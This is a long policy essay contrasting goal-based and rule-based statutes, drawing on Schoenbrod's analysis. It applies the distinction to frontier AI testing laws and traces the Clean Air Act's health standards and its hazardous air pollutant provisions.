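# Goal-based and rule-based statutes for AI safety

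## What separates a goal-based statute from a rule-based one

A goal-based statute states an objective, such as healthy air or safe workplaces, and gives someone else, usually a government agency, the power to decide what people and firms must do to reach it. A rule-based statute specifies the required conduct in its own text, so a reader can tell, at least in most situations, what the law permits and forbids. Legislatures have long used both to control industrial dangers such as smoke and unsafe buildings, and they now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. The European Union and some American states have enacted laws on the risks of the most capable AI systems, and members of the US Congress have proposed others.

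A statutory goal changes what a power station or an AI company must do only after someone turns it into requirements concrete enough to follow and check. A regulator, a standards body, an auditor or the firm itself may do this step, called delegated specification, and it may happen late or never. Lawmakers avoid this problem when they write the requirements themselves, but they have to know enough and agree enough to do so, and only they can update the text when it goes out of date.

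### Schoenbrod's test

The distinction comes from Schoenbrod (1982), in *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes*. Schoenbrod, a law professor, had helped put the US Clean Air Act of 1970 into effect as an attorney for the Natural Resources Defense Council, but had come to think the Act was a mistake. For him, a rule is a definition that separates permissible from impermissible future conduct, and it must rest on something outside the person who applies it. If the official's own judgment is part of what makes conduct lawful or unlawful, the text is not a rule. Lawmakers must also intend to apply the definition to cases as they come up.

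His illustration is a medieval city with dirty air. If the city bans burning coal, anyone can tell whether a given fire breaks the law, and the answer does not depend on which official looks at it. Suppose the city instead appoints a commissioner and empowers him to regulate which fuels people may burn and which trades they may carry on, with the aim of bringing soot and odour down to generally acceptable levels. Nobody can tell from his mandate whether coal is legal. He might ban it, ban it only near the market, or leave it alone and move the smiths outside the walls. Both laws are meant to make the air cleaner. In the coal ban, that goal is background that a judge may consult when the wording is unclear, whereas in the commissioner's law it is the command itself and the source of his power over everyone else.

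A coal ban still needs interpretation, and Schoenbrod expected litigation over whether it covers lignite and peat and whether it holds during an emergency shortage of other fuels. He accepted that the difference between the two kinds of statute may be a slippery slope, but he kept it because interpreting and policymaking call for different reasons. A judge deciding whether peat is coal looks for the choice lawmakers already made, whereas a commissioner picks a control by its consequences for the city. Interpretation is also self-limiting, because a court that has settled the status of peat will not ordinarily reopen the matter, while a commissioner has a duty to change the controls as times change.

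The same words can be closer to a rule in one society and closer to a goal in another. A ban on "unreasonable" emissions is close to a rule where customs about smoke are well settled, and it gradually becomes a goal as those customs dissolve. Schoenbrod gives the historical example of the 1914 American prohibition on "unfair methods of competition". Courts had already developed ideas about unfair trade when Congress passed it, so large categories of conduct were clearly allowed or clearly banned. He suspected that in later decades officials used the same words more like a general mandate. He concluded that the distinction can support a policy of preferring rule-based statutes, at least for air pollution, but is not sharp enough to support a legal rule against goal-based ones.

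Goal-based statutes come in two kinds, broad delegation and action-forcing. Under broad delegation, lawmakers give an agency wide power and loose guidance, such as a duty to act in the "public interest", and trust its experts to work out the rest. Louis Jaffe, an administrative lawyer whose work Schoenbrod discusses, thought this mostly moved political fights to less visible places, where agencies were reluctant to decide anything controversial. His remedy was a firm political judgment from Congress, backed by persistent public opinion. An action-forcing statute attempts this remedy by ordering the agency to take named steps by named dates and letting citizens sue if it does not. The model is the Clean Air Act of 1970. Earlier American air pollution laws had left officials so much discretion that by 1970 only one federal enforcement action had reached a court.

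Other writers stressed how much the two varieties differ, but Schoenbrod claims they share a structure, since in both Congress leaves someone else to choose whose conduct must change. A deadline fixes when the agency must decide but doesn't help it decide. In his view, the 1970 Act applied Jaffe's prescription as fervently as any law could and still did only half the job, because it promised health without settling which polluters would pay for it. I would not go quite so far, because a date and a right to sue give outsiders something to enforce, which a vague grant of power does not. How much that is worth is an empirical question.

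### Neighbouring distinctions

Writers on regulation use several other pairs of terms that sound like Schoenbrod's and mean something else.

Lawyers commonly contrast rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, with standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, while a court or an official settles a standard's content afterwards, when judging what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to write. Standards take more work to use, because each person has to guess how an adjudicator will apply them and the adjudicator has to work out the answer afresh. People are more likely to comply with the law when a rule makes it easier to find out what the law requires. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restates that how detailed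 a law is and when its detail is set are separate matters, so lawmakers can publish a very crude rule in advance, and a court can apply a finely graded standard after the fact.

Schoenbrod asks who supplies a law's content, while Kaplow asks when it is supplied. If an agency publishes its requirements before firms act, a goal-based statute has produced rules in Kaplow's sense. If the agency does not, and an official first works out what the goal required after an accident, the same statute operates as a standard. Kaplow's analysis also suggests that early detail is most useful where many people often face the same question, because a requirement has to be written only once, whereas without it people must guess each time they make a decision. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, which weakens the case for early detail in AI law, though a wrong guess by any one of them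 could do a great deal of damage.

Engineers and economists make a similar distinction between performance standards and design standards. A performance standard sets the outcome and lets the firm choose the means, while a design standard prescribes the means. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop for researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, traces the idea back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required Babylonian builders to make the walls of a house solid but let them choose the method. A loose performance standard might order a railway to control the plants beside its track so that they do not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, while a tight one might order it to keep them at least three feet away. Performance standards also differ in how directly they target the harm. A duty to prevent injuries in air crashes leaves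 an airline almost every choice of means, while a duty to fit engines that can reach cruising altitude quickly leaves it few.

The order "Be safe" is at the loose end of the range. According to a Mercatus Center paper, people at the US Federal Aviation Administration often described it as the purest performance standard. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies regulations by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they target one component of a problem or the whole of it. An order to fit a certain valve and a cap on a certain emission both target components. An order that a firm analyse its own hazards and plan for them, or a penalty for the explosion itself, addresses the whole problem.

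An outcome-based mandate is a legal duty to achieve a result, such as a level of risk, with the means left open. It can belong to either kind of statute, depending on whether the legislature has fixed the result tightly enough for an outsider to check it. For example, a limit on a power plant's emissions per unit of energy is a performance standard because the plant can choose its equipment. Schoenbrod lists such a limit among his examples of a rules approach, and if Congress writes the number, the statute is rule-based. Conversely, an agency acting under a vague statutory goal can order every firm to buy the same machine. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* warns that performance-based regulation can work poorly when nobody can define, measure or monitor performance adequately.

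The remaining pair is principle-based and rule-based regulation, which the legal scholar Julia Black has examined in articles on financial regulation. Decker's *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (2018), written for the British government, sets out the merits and drawbacks of a very similar pair, whose label is easy to confuse with Schoenbrod's. Black's and Decker's terms describe how a regulator writes requirements for the firms it oversees. Britain's financial regulator, for example, has a principle that a firm must conduct its business with integrity, and it also has a long rulebook. It issued both under powers that Parliament gave it, so a regulator can use either style under the same statute.

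### From the statute to the inspector

The soot commissioner's law must pass through several steps before it makes the air cleaner. The council sets the goal of keeping soot to a generally acceptable level. The commissioner decides what this means and publishes a regulation, such as a limit on how dark chimney smoke may be and for how many minutes. The limit requires an agreed way to measure darkness, so the regulation refers to a chart that a body of engineers drew up. A baker reads the regulation, or pays someone to read it, and decides to use drier wood and give new instructions to the boy who feeds the oven. An inspector then stands in the street with the chart and judges whether the smoke is too dark. Each of them adds content that the council left out, and the inspector can enforce only the requirements that result from these steps.

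In the United States, the agency usually supplies its part through notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a draft rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may send written comments. The agency must consider them before it publishes a final rule with an explanation. Firms or campaigners who object can sue, and judges may set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily. The procedure gives outsiders a say and lets firms read the rule in advance, but it is slow. Schoenbrod records that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent two years on a regulation to define "significant deterioration" of air quality and determine how the states were to prevent it.

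Technical standards often contain most of the content of a regulatory regime. In the European Union, a firm that follows a harmonised standard, written by a European standards body, is presumed to comply with the law the standard supports. Elsewhere, governments, trade associations and standards organisations write codes of practice that are not formally binding. Participants in Coglianese and Nash's workshop heard that such codes sometimes work in practice like the prescriptive rules that performance standards were meant to replace. Small firms may welcome this, since finding a way to meet a goal costs money and some would rather have exact instructions.

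A goal-based statute also changes the inspector's job. According to workshop participants, regulators who had worked from checklists of hardware found it hard to judge the quality of a firm's performance, and some participants guessed that the adjustment might take years, if not a generation. Firms worried instead that a loose standard would give the inspector too much discretion. A rule-based statute still leaves work to the agency, but less of it. Schoenbrod imagines a law that requires firms to use the best pollution controls already in use in their industry, as the EPA defines them. Under such a law, the agency mostly has to find out what firms already do, which is easier than deciding how much money a given improvement in air quality is worth.

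### One duty on AI testing, written two ways

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to regulate frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones. In its example, a principle would be that such systems "should be safe and secure", and a rule would require developers to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. These evaluations are meant to establish whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

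A legislature could address the same concern with either kind of statute. A hypothetical goal-based draft might prohibit frontier developers, the companies that train such systems, from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk to public safety, and require an agency to issue the testing requirements needed to prevent this. A hypothetical rule-based draft might forbid anyone to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless an independent team has run the tests in Schedule A during the previous sixty days and the model has scored below the limits in Schedule B.

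| Decision | Goal-based draft | Rule-based draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the duty covers | The agency, by defining "frontier" | The legislature, through the computing threshold |
| Which dangers to test for | The agency | The legislature, in Schedule A |
| How hard testers must work to draw out a hidden ability | The agency, or whoever writes its technical standards | The legislature, as far as Schedule A goes; the testers beyond that |
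| What result bars release | The agency | The legislature, in Schedule B |
| Whether a modified copy counts as a new model | The agency, which can revise its own definition | A court, by interpreting the statute |
| When to replace an outdated test | The agency, after notice and comment | The legislature, by amendment |

The row on modified copies is the lignite question in a new setting. The row on drawing out abilities matters because a team that makes little effort can wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. A legislature that specifies the tests but not the effort leaves part of the decision to the testers, perhaps without noticing. The usual argument against the rule-based draft is that AI changes quickly. Schuett and colleagues accept that specific rules can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, but they also expect principles to cost more to enforce and to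 leave developers less certain of their duties.

The sample rule from Schuett and colleagues requires developers to follow "the protocol set forth in" a source it leaves blank. If lawmakers write the protocol into the statute, the statute passes Schoenbrod's test. If an agency writes it later, developers face a precise requirement that came from a goal-based law. Schuett and colleagues' framework allows for this because it treats how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it as separate choices. They would begin with principles under close oversight and move towards rules over time.

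Lawmakers who dislike both drafts might instead require "reasonable" testing and name no agency, but for now that duty would operate as a goal. On Schoenbrod's account, "reasonable" would be only as precise as the trade's settled customs make it, and Schuett and colleagues assume that many AI safety practices are still nascent. The developer would therefore first decide what the duty required, and a court might revise that decision after something had gone wrong.

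### Why the clause is the unit to classify

Few laws are purely goal-based or purely rule-based. Schoenbrod sorted the Clean Air Act section by section. The Act's best-known part, under which the EPA sets air quality standards and the states write plans to meet them, is a goal. A factory doesn't break the law merely because the air around it is dirty, since many sources contribute and the state or the EPA sets the controls on each factory. Schoenbrod also classed the part on new industrial plants as a goal. It looks more concrete because it calls for the reduction achievable with the best adequately demonstrated system, "taking into account the cost", but Congress left open how much weight cost should have.

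The Act's provisions on cars are hard to classify. They were worded as a rule, ordering manufacturers to cut certain emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by a set date. But the Act's chief author, Senator Edmund Muskie, had assured Congress that manufacturers who still could not comply after a one-year extension could come back for relief. Schoenbrod therefore doubted that Congress intended to apply the 90 per cent figure, and without that intention he would not count it as a rule. In 1977 Congress studied what the industry could do and enacted limits that it seriously expected manufacturers to meet. Schoenbrod called these an unambiguous rules statute, except for the final cut in carbon monoxide, which officials could postpone.

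The European Union's AI Act also mixes the two. According to Schuett and colleagues' summary, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must, among other things, assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duty to mitigate is a goal, while the duty to report is closer to a rule once someone has defined "serious".

Regulators also combine design and performance standards in their own requirements. The US Federal Railroad Administration ordered builders to design certain parts of train cars to absorb the force of a crash (a design standard) and set how much force those parts must absorb in crash tests (a performance standard). Other regulations prescribe a technology but include an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it can show that the method works as well.

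### Four questions to put to a safety law

Because laws so often mix goals and rules, a verdict on goal-based law in general would be worth little. Coglianese and Nash also found no systematic empirical study comparing performance standards with other kinds of regulation, despite searching the academic literature, asking colleagues and appealing to an international mailing list. Instead, one can follow particular laws from enactment onwards and ask the same questions about each.

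The first question is whether anyone specified the details on time. An action-forcing statute sets a deadline to judge this by, and lawmakers sometimes add a fallback rule that takes effect automatically if the regulator misses it. Broad delegation sets no deadline, so one has to look at how long firms and the public went without requirements. A rule-based statute already contains the details when it is enacted, but the question arises again when the text becomes outdated and the legislature has to amend it.

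Enforcement can also fail, even when the details are excellent. Schoenbrod expected the controls that agencies write under a goal to be harder to enforce. When limits vary between factories and may change again, each firm has a reason to contest its own limit and wait, especially if it suspects that a competitor will get easier treatment by resisting.

The third question concerns agency workarounds, in which an agency avoids applying a statute as written by granting exemptions, relaxing a definition or never beginning a procedure. Schoenbrod's examples include the EPA's tendency to avoid listing harmful pollutants. A workaround can be a sign of timidity or industry pressure, but it can also be a sensible response to a command that nobody could carry out literally. Rule-based statutes have workarounds too, such as waivers or a legislature's signals that it will relent.

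The last thing to examine is what happened to the harm, and this evidence is the easiest to misread. Schoenbrod thought the 1970 Act was bound to miss its stated goals, because any level of emissions carries some risk. He thought some progress against pollution was also inevitable, because public demand for regulation was already producing results before the Act could. So neither cleaner air nor a missed target proves whether a statute worked. That depends on how much harm there would have been under a different law, or under none, which for most statutes can only be estimated.

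## The Clean Air Act of 1970: a health goal with deadlines

Nearly all the air pollution laws that the US Congress passed before 1970 left the controversial decisions to others. In 1955 it declared that air pollution was the responsibility of state and local governments and offered them research and advice. In 1963 it added grants and let federal officials act against polluters, but only in narrow circumstances and after an awkward series of conferences. In 1965 it told officials to regulate emissions from new cars based on feasibility and cost, and the officials required less of manufacturers than existing technology allowed. The Air Quality Act of 1967 came closest to a national scheme. It required each state to choose air quality goals consistent with federal findings on each pollutant and then write a plan for reaching them. A federal agency could take over from a state that did nothing,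 but the procedure was too cumbersome for this threat to be credible.

By then the problem had become politically dangerous. Smog was keeping children in Southern California home from school, and one summer brought daily pollution alerts from Boston to Washington. A study group led by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader accused Senator Muskie, who hoped to become president, of selling out on clean air. Muskie answered with a bill to protect health everywhere in the country by fixed dates. The Senate passed its version 73 to 0, and the House passed its own 375 to 1. One congressman, William Ryan, objected that the House bill was too uncontroversial to work, and Schoenbrod notes that nobody replied. President Nixon signed the Act on the last day of 1970.

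### From the list to the chimney

The EPA first had to list each harmful pollutant that came from numerous sources. Within fifteen months of listing one, it had to set a national ambient air quality standard, which is a limit on the pollutant's concentration in the air people breathe. The primary standard had to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the EPA could not consider cost in setting it. A secondary standard, with a looser timetable, protected things such as crops, buildings and visibility.

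Each state then had nine months to submit a plan for meeting the standards everywhere within its borders, and the EPA had four months to approve or reject it. If a state failed to produce an adequate plan, the EPA was supposed to write one. The plan had to achieve the primary standard within three years of approval, or five if the necessary technology was not yet available. Citizens could sue polluters if they broke a limit, or the EPA if it missed a mandatory step, and courts could award them lawyers' fees.

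The EPA set the limits for new plants and cars, and could consider cost when it did. The states had to get any further cuts needed to meet the health standard, mostly from factories where people already worked and cars that voters already drove. The Act's sponsors accepted that some plants might close, but they hoped the threat of closure would push industry to invent better controls, an approach lawyers later called technology-forcing.

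The EPA issued its first standards in 1971, at about the levels the sponsors expected. They allowed, for example, nine parts per million of carbon monoxide and 0.08 parts per million of photochemical oxidants, the group of pollutants that includes ozone. Nobody challenged the primary standards in court, probably because few people could tell from these numbers what they would have to give up. They found out when officials worked out what individual places would have to do to meet the standards. To comply on time, the Los Angeles area would have had to cut its petrol use by more than 80 per cent, and Manhattan's business districts would have lost 30 to 40 per cent of their parking.

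### How officials deflated the Act

The president could dismiss the EPA's head, Congress controlled the agency's budget, and state officials answered to voters. None of them wanted to ration petrol, yet the statute gave officials no lawful way to trade health against cost. Schoenbrod describes six practices by which officials, and eventually Congress, cut the Act's demands to what was politically possible while leaving its promise in the text. He calls this the deflation of the Act. He attributes much of what the EPA did to a wish to preserve some of its power and make the most of limited resources, not to bad faith.

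Listing a pollutant triggered a chain of strict duties. An agency can avoid such duties by not listing, so officials had a reason not to recognise a danger officially. The Act itself effectively listed five widespread pollutants, and its sponsors expected the EPA to add five more within a month. The agency added one, nitrogen dioxide, in early 1971 and then refused to list others, claiming that it had discretion over the choice. A court made it add lead in 1976. The agency was just as reluctant to list toxic pollutants, which the next section covers.

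When the EPA did set a standard, it could quietly take cost into account. Officially it ignored cost, but it prepared a formal analysis of compliance costs at the same time. Most of these pollutants have no safe threshold, so a standard that ignored cost would have to be zero. In 1997 the EPA tightened its ozone standard from 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour, to 0.08 over eight hours, while conceding that it could find no threshold. Giovinazzo, in *Defending Overstatement*, a 2006 article on the Act, concludes that the agency must have weighed cost. He relies on two legal scholars, Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant, who found that the evidence for tightening the standard also pointed to significant harm at the new level. Industry groups challenged the 1997 standards in the Supreme Court, which held unanimously in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost. In a separate opinion,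 Justice Breyer suggested that "safe" can mean a tolerable risk, as it does for football equipment. Giovinazzo replies that people tolerate a risk only because removing it would cost them something. His reply is persuasive, but it does not prove what officials had in mind.

Controls on motorists rarely took effect. In 1971 and 1972 the EPA let states leave transport measures out of their first plans. A federal court ruled this illegal in 1973, and the states then had to submit them. Many submitted nothing, and only two produced plans that the EPA could approve. Meanwhile, under another court's order, the agency wrote a transport plan for Los Angeles that included petrol rationing. After a public outcry it revoked the rationing in 1976, while acknowledging that the statute gave it no authority to do so.

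Many of the plans that states did submit worked only on paper, and the EPA approved them anyway. A state could avoid measuring its dirtiest air. Through years of controversy, New York City measured one important traffic pollutant at only three street-level sites, although the responsible agencies had found that those monitors were unreliable and that the city needed forty-five. A state could also choose favourable assumptions when it predicted the effect of its controls. In a 1976 case the EPA conceded that its projections might be wrong by 150 per cent for annual averages and 200 per cent for short-term concentrations, but the court still upheld the EPA's approval of the plan. In 1980 consultants judged that a third of the emission cuts claimed in one Los Angeles plan would definitely happen, a third definitely would not, and the rest were possible.

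Congress repeatedly extended the deadlines. States were due to meet the first health standards by 1975, and the EPA routinely granted two more years. When it became clear that many places would also miss the 1977 date, Congress moved it to 1982, and to 1987 for certain pollutants that come mainly from vehicles. Many areas missed those dates too, and Congress extended them again in 1990. According to Giovinazzo, more than half of the 230 counties that violated a standard in 1990 still did so twelve years later, and in 2002 about 146 million Americans lived in areas where the air failed at least one standard. The 146 million figure may partly reflect the stricter standards of 1997.

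The least visible escape was lax enforcement. While a state was drafting its plan, relief for one factory meant tighter limits on others, because the total still had to meet the standard. Once the plan was in force, officials could go easy on a factory without tightening limits elsewhere. New York's plan, for example, required tolls on the bridges over the Harlem and East rivers to raise money for public transport. When the authorities did not carry it out, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued and won a court order against the governor and the mayor. Schoenbrod (1989), in *Environmental Law and Growing Up*, recalls that all but two of the city's members of Congress then called for an amendment to avoid the tolls, and that one of those two supported tolls on every bridge except those into his own district. Congress effectively removed the requirement in 1977.

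### Lead in petrol

Citizens used the Act to get limits on lead in petrol, but it took years. Congress had given the EPA a separate power to regulate fuels, either to curb harmful pollutants or to protect the emission controls on cars, which leaded petrol damages. In October 1973, after a suit by NRDC, a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA must decide whether to regulate lead in petrol. The agency then set limits, which Ethyl Corporation, a maker of lead additives, challenged. The EPA had to argue that it could act on suspected risks, and the court sided with it in 1976.

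NRDC had also sued in March 1974 to make the EPA list lead as a widespread pollutant and set a health standard for it. In 1976 the appeals court upheld an order requiring the agency to do so. While the agency was working on the standard, Senator Thomas Eagleton of Missouri pressed it to consider the lead industry's importance to his state's economy. As Schoenbrod points out, Eagleton had played a prominent part in passing the 1970 Act. The industry then challenged the standard and lost in 1980, when a court confirmed that the EPA must not consider cost in setting such standards. More than six years had passed between NRDC's complaint and the decision upholding the standard. Enforcement still depended on measurement, and an internal EPA memorandum reported in 1982 that monitors often underestimated lead because they stood too high, too far from roads or upwind of them.

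In the same year, the Reagan administration's EPA proposed to weaken the limits on lead in petrol. The public protested, and by the end of October the agency had strengthened them instead. This fits Schoenbrod's argument about visibility. People can form a view on a national limit for a product they buy, but almost nobody follows a dispute about which weather data a state used to model one chimney. The episode also complicates his case, because an agency wrote the limit that people defended.

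### A right that bound no polluter

Schoenbrod blamed the Act's structure and thought better administrators would not have solved the problem. Congress gave everyone a right to healthy air but imposed the matching duty only on the EPA. A resident of a smoggy district could sue the agency for skipping a step or a factory for exceeding an existing limit, but no polluter had a duty to provide clean air. Congress also said that each state "shall" adopt a plan, but if a state refused, the job passed to the EPA, which had neither the staff nor the mandate to inspect exhaust pipes and manage traffic across the country.

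Schoenbrod describes four things that people working under the Act could not do. One was to "join issue", or argue directly about the point in dispute, which was how much risk people would accept to avoid how much cost. Because Congress had made health absolute, the EPA could not admit to weighing cost without inviting defeat in court, and industry was under similar pressure to argue about health. Both sides therefore fought over technical details. Schoenbrod accepts that the political climate later changed, but he answers the objection that politicians merely lost their nerve by arguing that Congress had chosen only in the abstract in 1970, before anyone had weighed the benefits of clean air against a particular list of controls.

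Officials could not complete the procedures either. By 1977 the country had 247 air quality regions, each with separate plans for different pollutants. States kept revising the plans, and the EPA had to rule on every revision. Florida had nineteen revisions awaiting a decision, some since 1974. Schoenbrod later counted five steps from the decision to regulate a pollutant to a federally written plan, each taking at least one to two years. In 1978 the government dropped an enforcement case in Arizona and agreed to pay the defendant's legal fees because the EPA could not produce the documents that made up the plan.

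Even when the paperwork was in order, the EPA often could not decide. Congress had treated its job as the technical one of applying a health goal, but in practice the agency had to choose who would pay. Pollution that crosses state lines was the first reason Congress stated for the Act. More than a decade later, the EPA had never acted on the grounds that factories in one state were polluting another's air, and it let states ignore incoming pollution when judging their own plans.

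Enforcement also suffered, because a firm that contested its limit could attack any of the measurements and calculations behind it. Douglas Costle, who ran the EPA under President Carter, said that companies often found it cheaper to hire modellers and lawyers than to install pollution controls. Technology-forcing could also discourage invention, because a firm that invented a better control had reason to expect the EPA to tighten the limits on new plants and the states to assign the firm a larger share of the clean-up.

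In a 1980 article on the Act's treatment of coal, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler saw many of the same failures but drew a nearly opposite lesson. According to Schoenbrod, they thought able and conscientious officials had failed because the organisation gave them no incentive to ask hard questions. Ackerman and Hassler would have kept the goal and made it measurable. For instance, Congress might order the EPA to improve the air enough to add 25,000 years to the life expectancies of the American people by 1984, and let the agency find the most efficient way to do it. Congress would then have to say how much it wanted health to improve, and the EPA would have a target it could reach.

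Schoenbrod objected that such a target would still not settle whose emissions had to fall. The EPA could also meet the target on paper, because its own computers would count the years saved, a danger Ackerman and Hassler had raised themselves. This second objection would be much weaker if someone outside the agency did the counting. The first objection is harder to answer. Schoenbrod pointed out that eastern coal interests opposed the approach Ackerman and Hassler preferred, and that in 1977 the chairmen of both congressional committees overseeing the EPA came from West Virginia.

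### What happened to the air

In 1981 the National Commission on Air Quality, which Congress had set up, defended the Act by its results. Between 1973 and 1978, average concentrations of carbon monoxide fell by 33 per cent, sulphur dioxide by 20 per cent and suspended particles by 7 per cent. Schoenbrod disputed how much of this improvement was due to the goal. He attributed most of the fall in carbon monoxide to the limits Congress itself had written for new cars. Emissions of sulphur dioxide fell by only 9 per cent between 1970 and 1978, and he suspected that convenient monitoring explained some of the gap between that figure and the fall in concentrations. Some regions had also met the standard by building taller chimneys, which carried the sulphur to other states. Costle acknowledged that sulphur concentrations had dropped more between 1964 and 1972 than afterwards, largely because states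 had encouraged a switch from coal to oil and gas in the late 1960s.

Giovinazzo and the legal scholar Richard Revesz disagree about how well the states were controlling air pollution before 1970. Revesz argues that air quality was already improving, while Giovinazzo cites EPA data showing that national emissions of the main pollutants rose rapidly during the 1960s. Both could be right, because the air in cities can get cleaner while the country's total emissions rise.

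The longer record is much better. *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (Carlson and Burtraw 2019), a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports these average falls by about 2015: lead 99 per cent, carbon monoxide 86 per cent, sulphur dioxide 84 per cent, nitrogen dioxide 60 per cent and ozone 32 per cent. The Act was more than symbolic, but these figures cover its whole regime, including the rules that Congress and the EPA added over the years.

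Giovinazzo offers a reason to think that the absolute goal helped. He argues that Congress overstated its demands deliberately. By 1977 it knew from the National Academy of Sciences that the assumption of a safe threshold was false, and a House committee called the threshold "a necessary myth". Congress kept it because many people each gain a little from clean air, while a few powerful industries bear most of the cost and can lobby at every later stage. Lawmakers removed the usual excuses for inaction in advance, but left the EPA room to be practical about how it carried out its duties. Courts often held the agency to those duties. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a St Louis power company could not escape a state plan by arguing that compliance was infeasible. The lead suits also support Giovinazzo, since NRDC won by pointing to a duty that the EPA could not refuse.

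Giovinazzo's main example shows the limits of the device. In 2003 the EPA declared that the Act gave it no authority over carbon dioxide, and in 2005 an appeals court upheld its refusal to regulate. The Supreme Court later held that greenhouse gases fall within the Act's definition of an air pollutant, so the commitment eventually held, but the agency had done nothing under it for years. Giovinazzo also counted on judges to defer to the EPA's pragmatic readings of the statute, but the Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024.

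Carlson and Burtraw put more weight on adaptability. The Act has lasted under presidents of both parties, which they attribute partly to its regular procedures for considering new information. The EPA must review each air standard every five years, with expert advice and public comment, so firms can see changes coming. They conclude that an agency needs broad discretion to adapt, limited by deadlines, citizen suits and shared responsibility with the states. Schoenbrod had found that officials used this discretion to weaken the Act. The two findings are compatible, because the same discretion let the EPA approve a hopeless plan and tighten a standard, and the outcome depended largely on whether somebody could sue. Carlson and Burtraw also found significant failures in the regulation of factories.

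Fine particles provide the best evidence for the goal. In 1997 the EPA set its first standards for particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, and concentrations fell by 37 per cent over about fifteen years. If Congress had fixed a list of pollutants in 1970, it would have had to amend the statute first. Lead is a mixed case, because citizens used the Act's mandatory duties to make the agency act, but the limits on petrol were specific requirements on refiners. For carbon monoxide, early evidence suggests that the rules for new cars caused most of the reduction. Much of the fall in sulphur dioxide came from fuel switching and an emissions trading programme that Congress added in 1990. Ozone fell least, and its control depended heavily on state plans covering cars, factories and many other sources. Carlson and Burtraw call it one of the toughest pollutants to control, so the weakness of the plans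 may be only part of the reason.

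## Toxic air pollutants under a goal, then under a list

Hazardous air pollutants, such as asbestos and vinyl chloride, can cause cancer or other serious illnesses. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit them directly, rather than through the national air standards and state plans it used for other pollutants. For twenty years the agency did very little with this power. In 1990 Congress replaced the open-ended duty with a list of pollutants and a formula for limiting them. Because the agency and the problem stayed the same, section 112 allows an unusually direct comparison between a goal and something closer to a rule.

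### Eight pollutants in twenty years

Under the 1970 text, the EPA had to publish a list of the pollutants it judged hazardous. Once it listed one, it had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to issue final ones, at a level that "provides an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". It could drop the limits only if public hearings showed that the pollutant was clearly not hazardous. Citizens could sue to enforce these steps, but Congress set no deadline for listing a pollutant.

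By 1990 the EPA had listed eight pollutants: asbestos, mercury, beryllium, vinyl chloride, benzene, radioactive substances, arsenic and coke-oven emissions. It had regulated all of them except coke-oven emissions. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) also counts seven substances regulated in two decades. The agency knew of many more candidates, having drawn up a list of thirty-seven priority pollutants in 1977. Estimates of the cancers associated with those thirty-seven ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year.

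Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), blames the design of section 112 more than the people who applied it. The EPA partly funded his research, which is a reason for caution, but the agency's record supports him. Five EPA heads in a row, with different party loyalties, made slow progress. Environmental groups had expected better of the Carter administration, but it issued no final limits on any hazardous pollutant.

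The main difficulty was again that the EPA assumed no carcinogen had a safe threshold. Taken literally, an ample margin of safety might therefore mean zero emissions. In 1979 the agency said a zero limit would end activities including steelmaking, oil refining and generating electricity from coal or nuclear energy. Removing a chemical from the list was also almost impossible, because hardly anyone could prove that it was clearly harmless.

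The EPA responded by demanding more and more evidence before it listed a pollutant. Staff wrote a health assessment, which took one to two years, and outside scientists then reviewed it for another three to six months. From 1977 the assessment usually had to cover every health effect of a pollutant, even when the evidence on cancer alone would have justified listing it. By June 1983 the EPA had begun assessments for nineteen of the thirty-seven priority pollutants, and its scientific advisers had approved two.

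The deadlines made the EPA more cautious still. Staff needed at least two years to draft limits for a newly listed pollutant and another year to finish them, but Congress allowed one year in all. Each listing therefore exposed the agency to a lawsuit it was likely to lose. When courts ordered it to propose limits on arsenic and radioactive emissions, it had to move staff from other projects. It proposed the limits on radioactive emissions before it had estimated the risk, then withdrew them as unnecessary, and a judge held the EPA's administrator in contempt. Graham found signs that the agency had started to delay listing pollutants until draft limits were ready.

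Even after listing a pollutant, the EPA did not apply the text literally. It admitted that it knew of no safe level of asbestos, but it rejected a ban, partly because of the economic consequences. Instead, it limited visible emissions and certain working practices. Environmental groups chose not to challenge this in court.

The legal scholar John Dwyer criticised laws of this kind in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). In Giovinazzo's summary, such mandates are "more symbolic than functional" because they promise an environment without risk but do not explain how to achieve it. Dwyer thought legislators gained politically from voting for health and against trading lives for money, while agencies and courts had to decide how much risk to allow. Giovinazzo defends overstated mandates because they bind an agency to act, as the lead suits showed. That defence is weaker for hazardous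 pollutants, because the EPA had to regulate a pollutant only after listing it, and it could postpone the listing.

### The vinyl chloride ruling

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make plastics, and a strong carcinogen with no known safe level. When the EPA proposed limits in 1975, it thought its duty could mean either banning all emissions, which might close a whole industry, or requiring the lowest level that the best available controls could reach. It chose the second and expected emissions to fall by 95 per cent. It estimated that uncontrolled plants caused from less than one to twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them, but it did not say whether the risk remaining after controls was acceptable.

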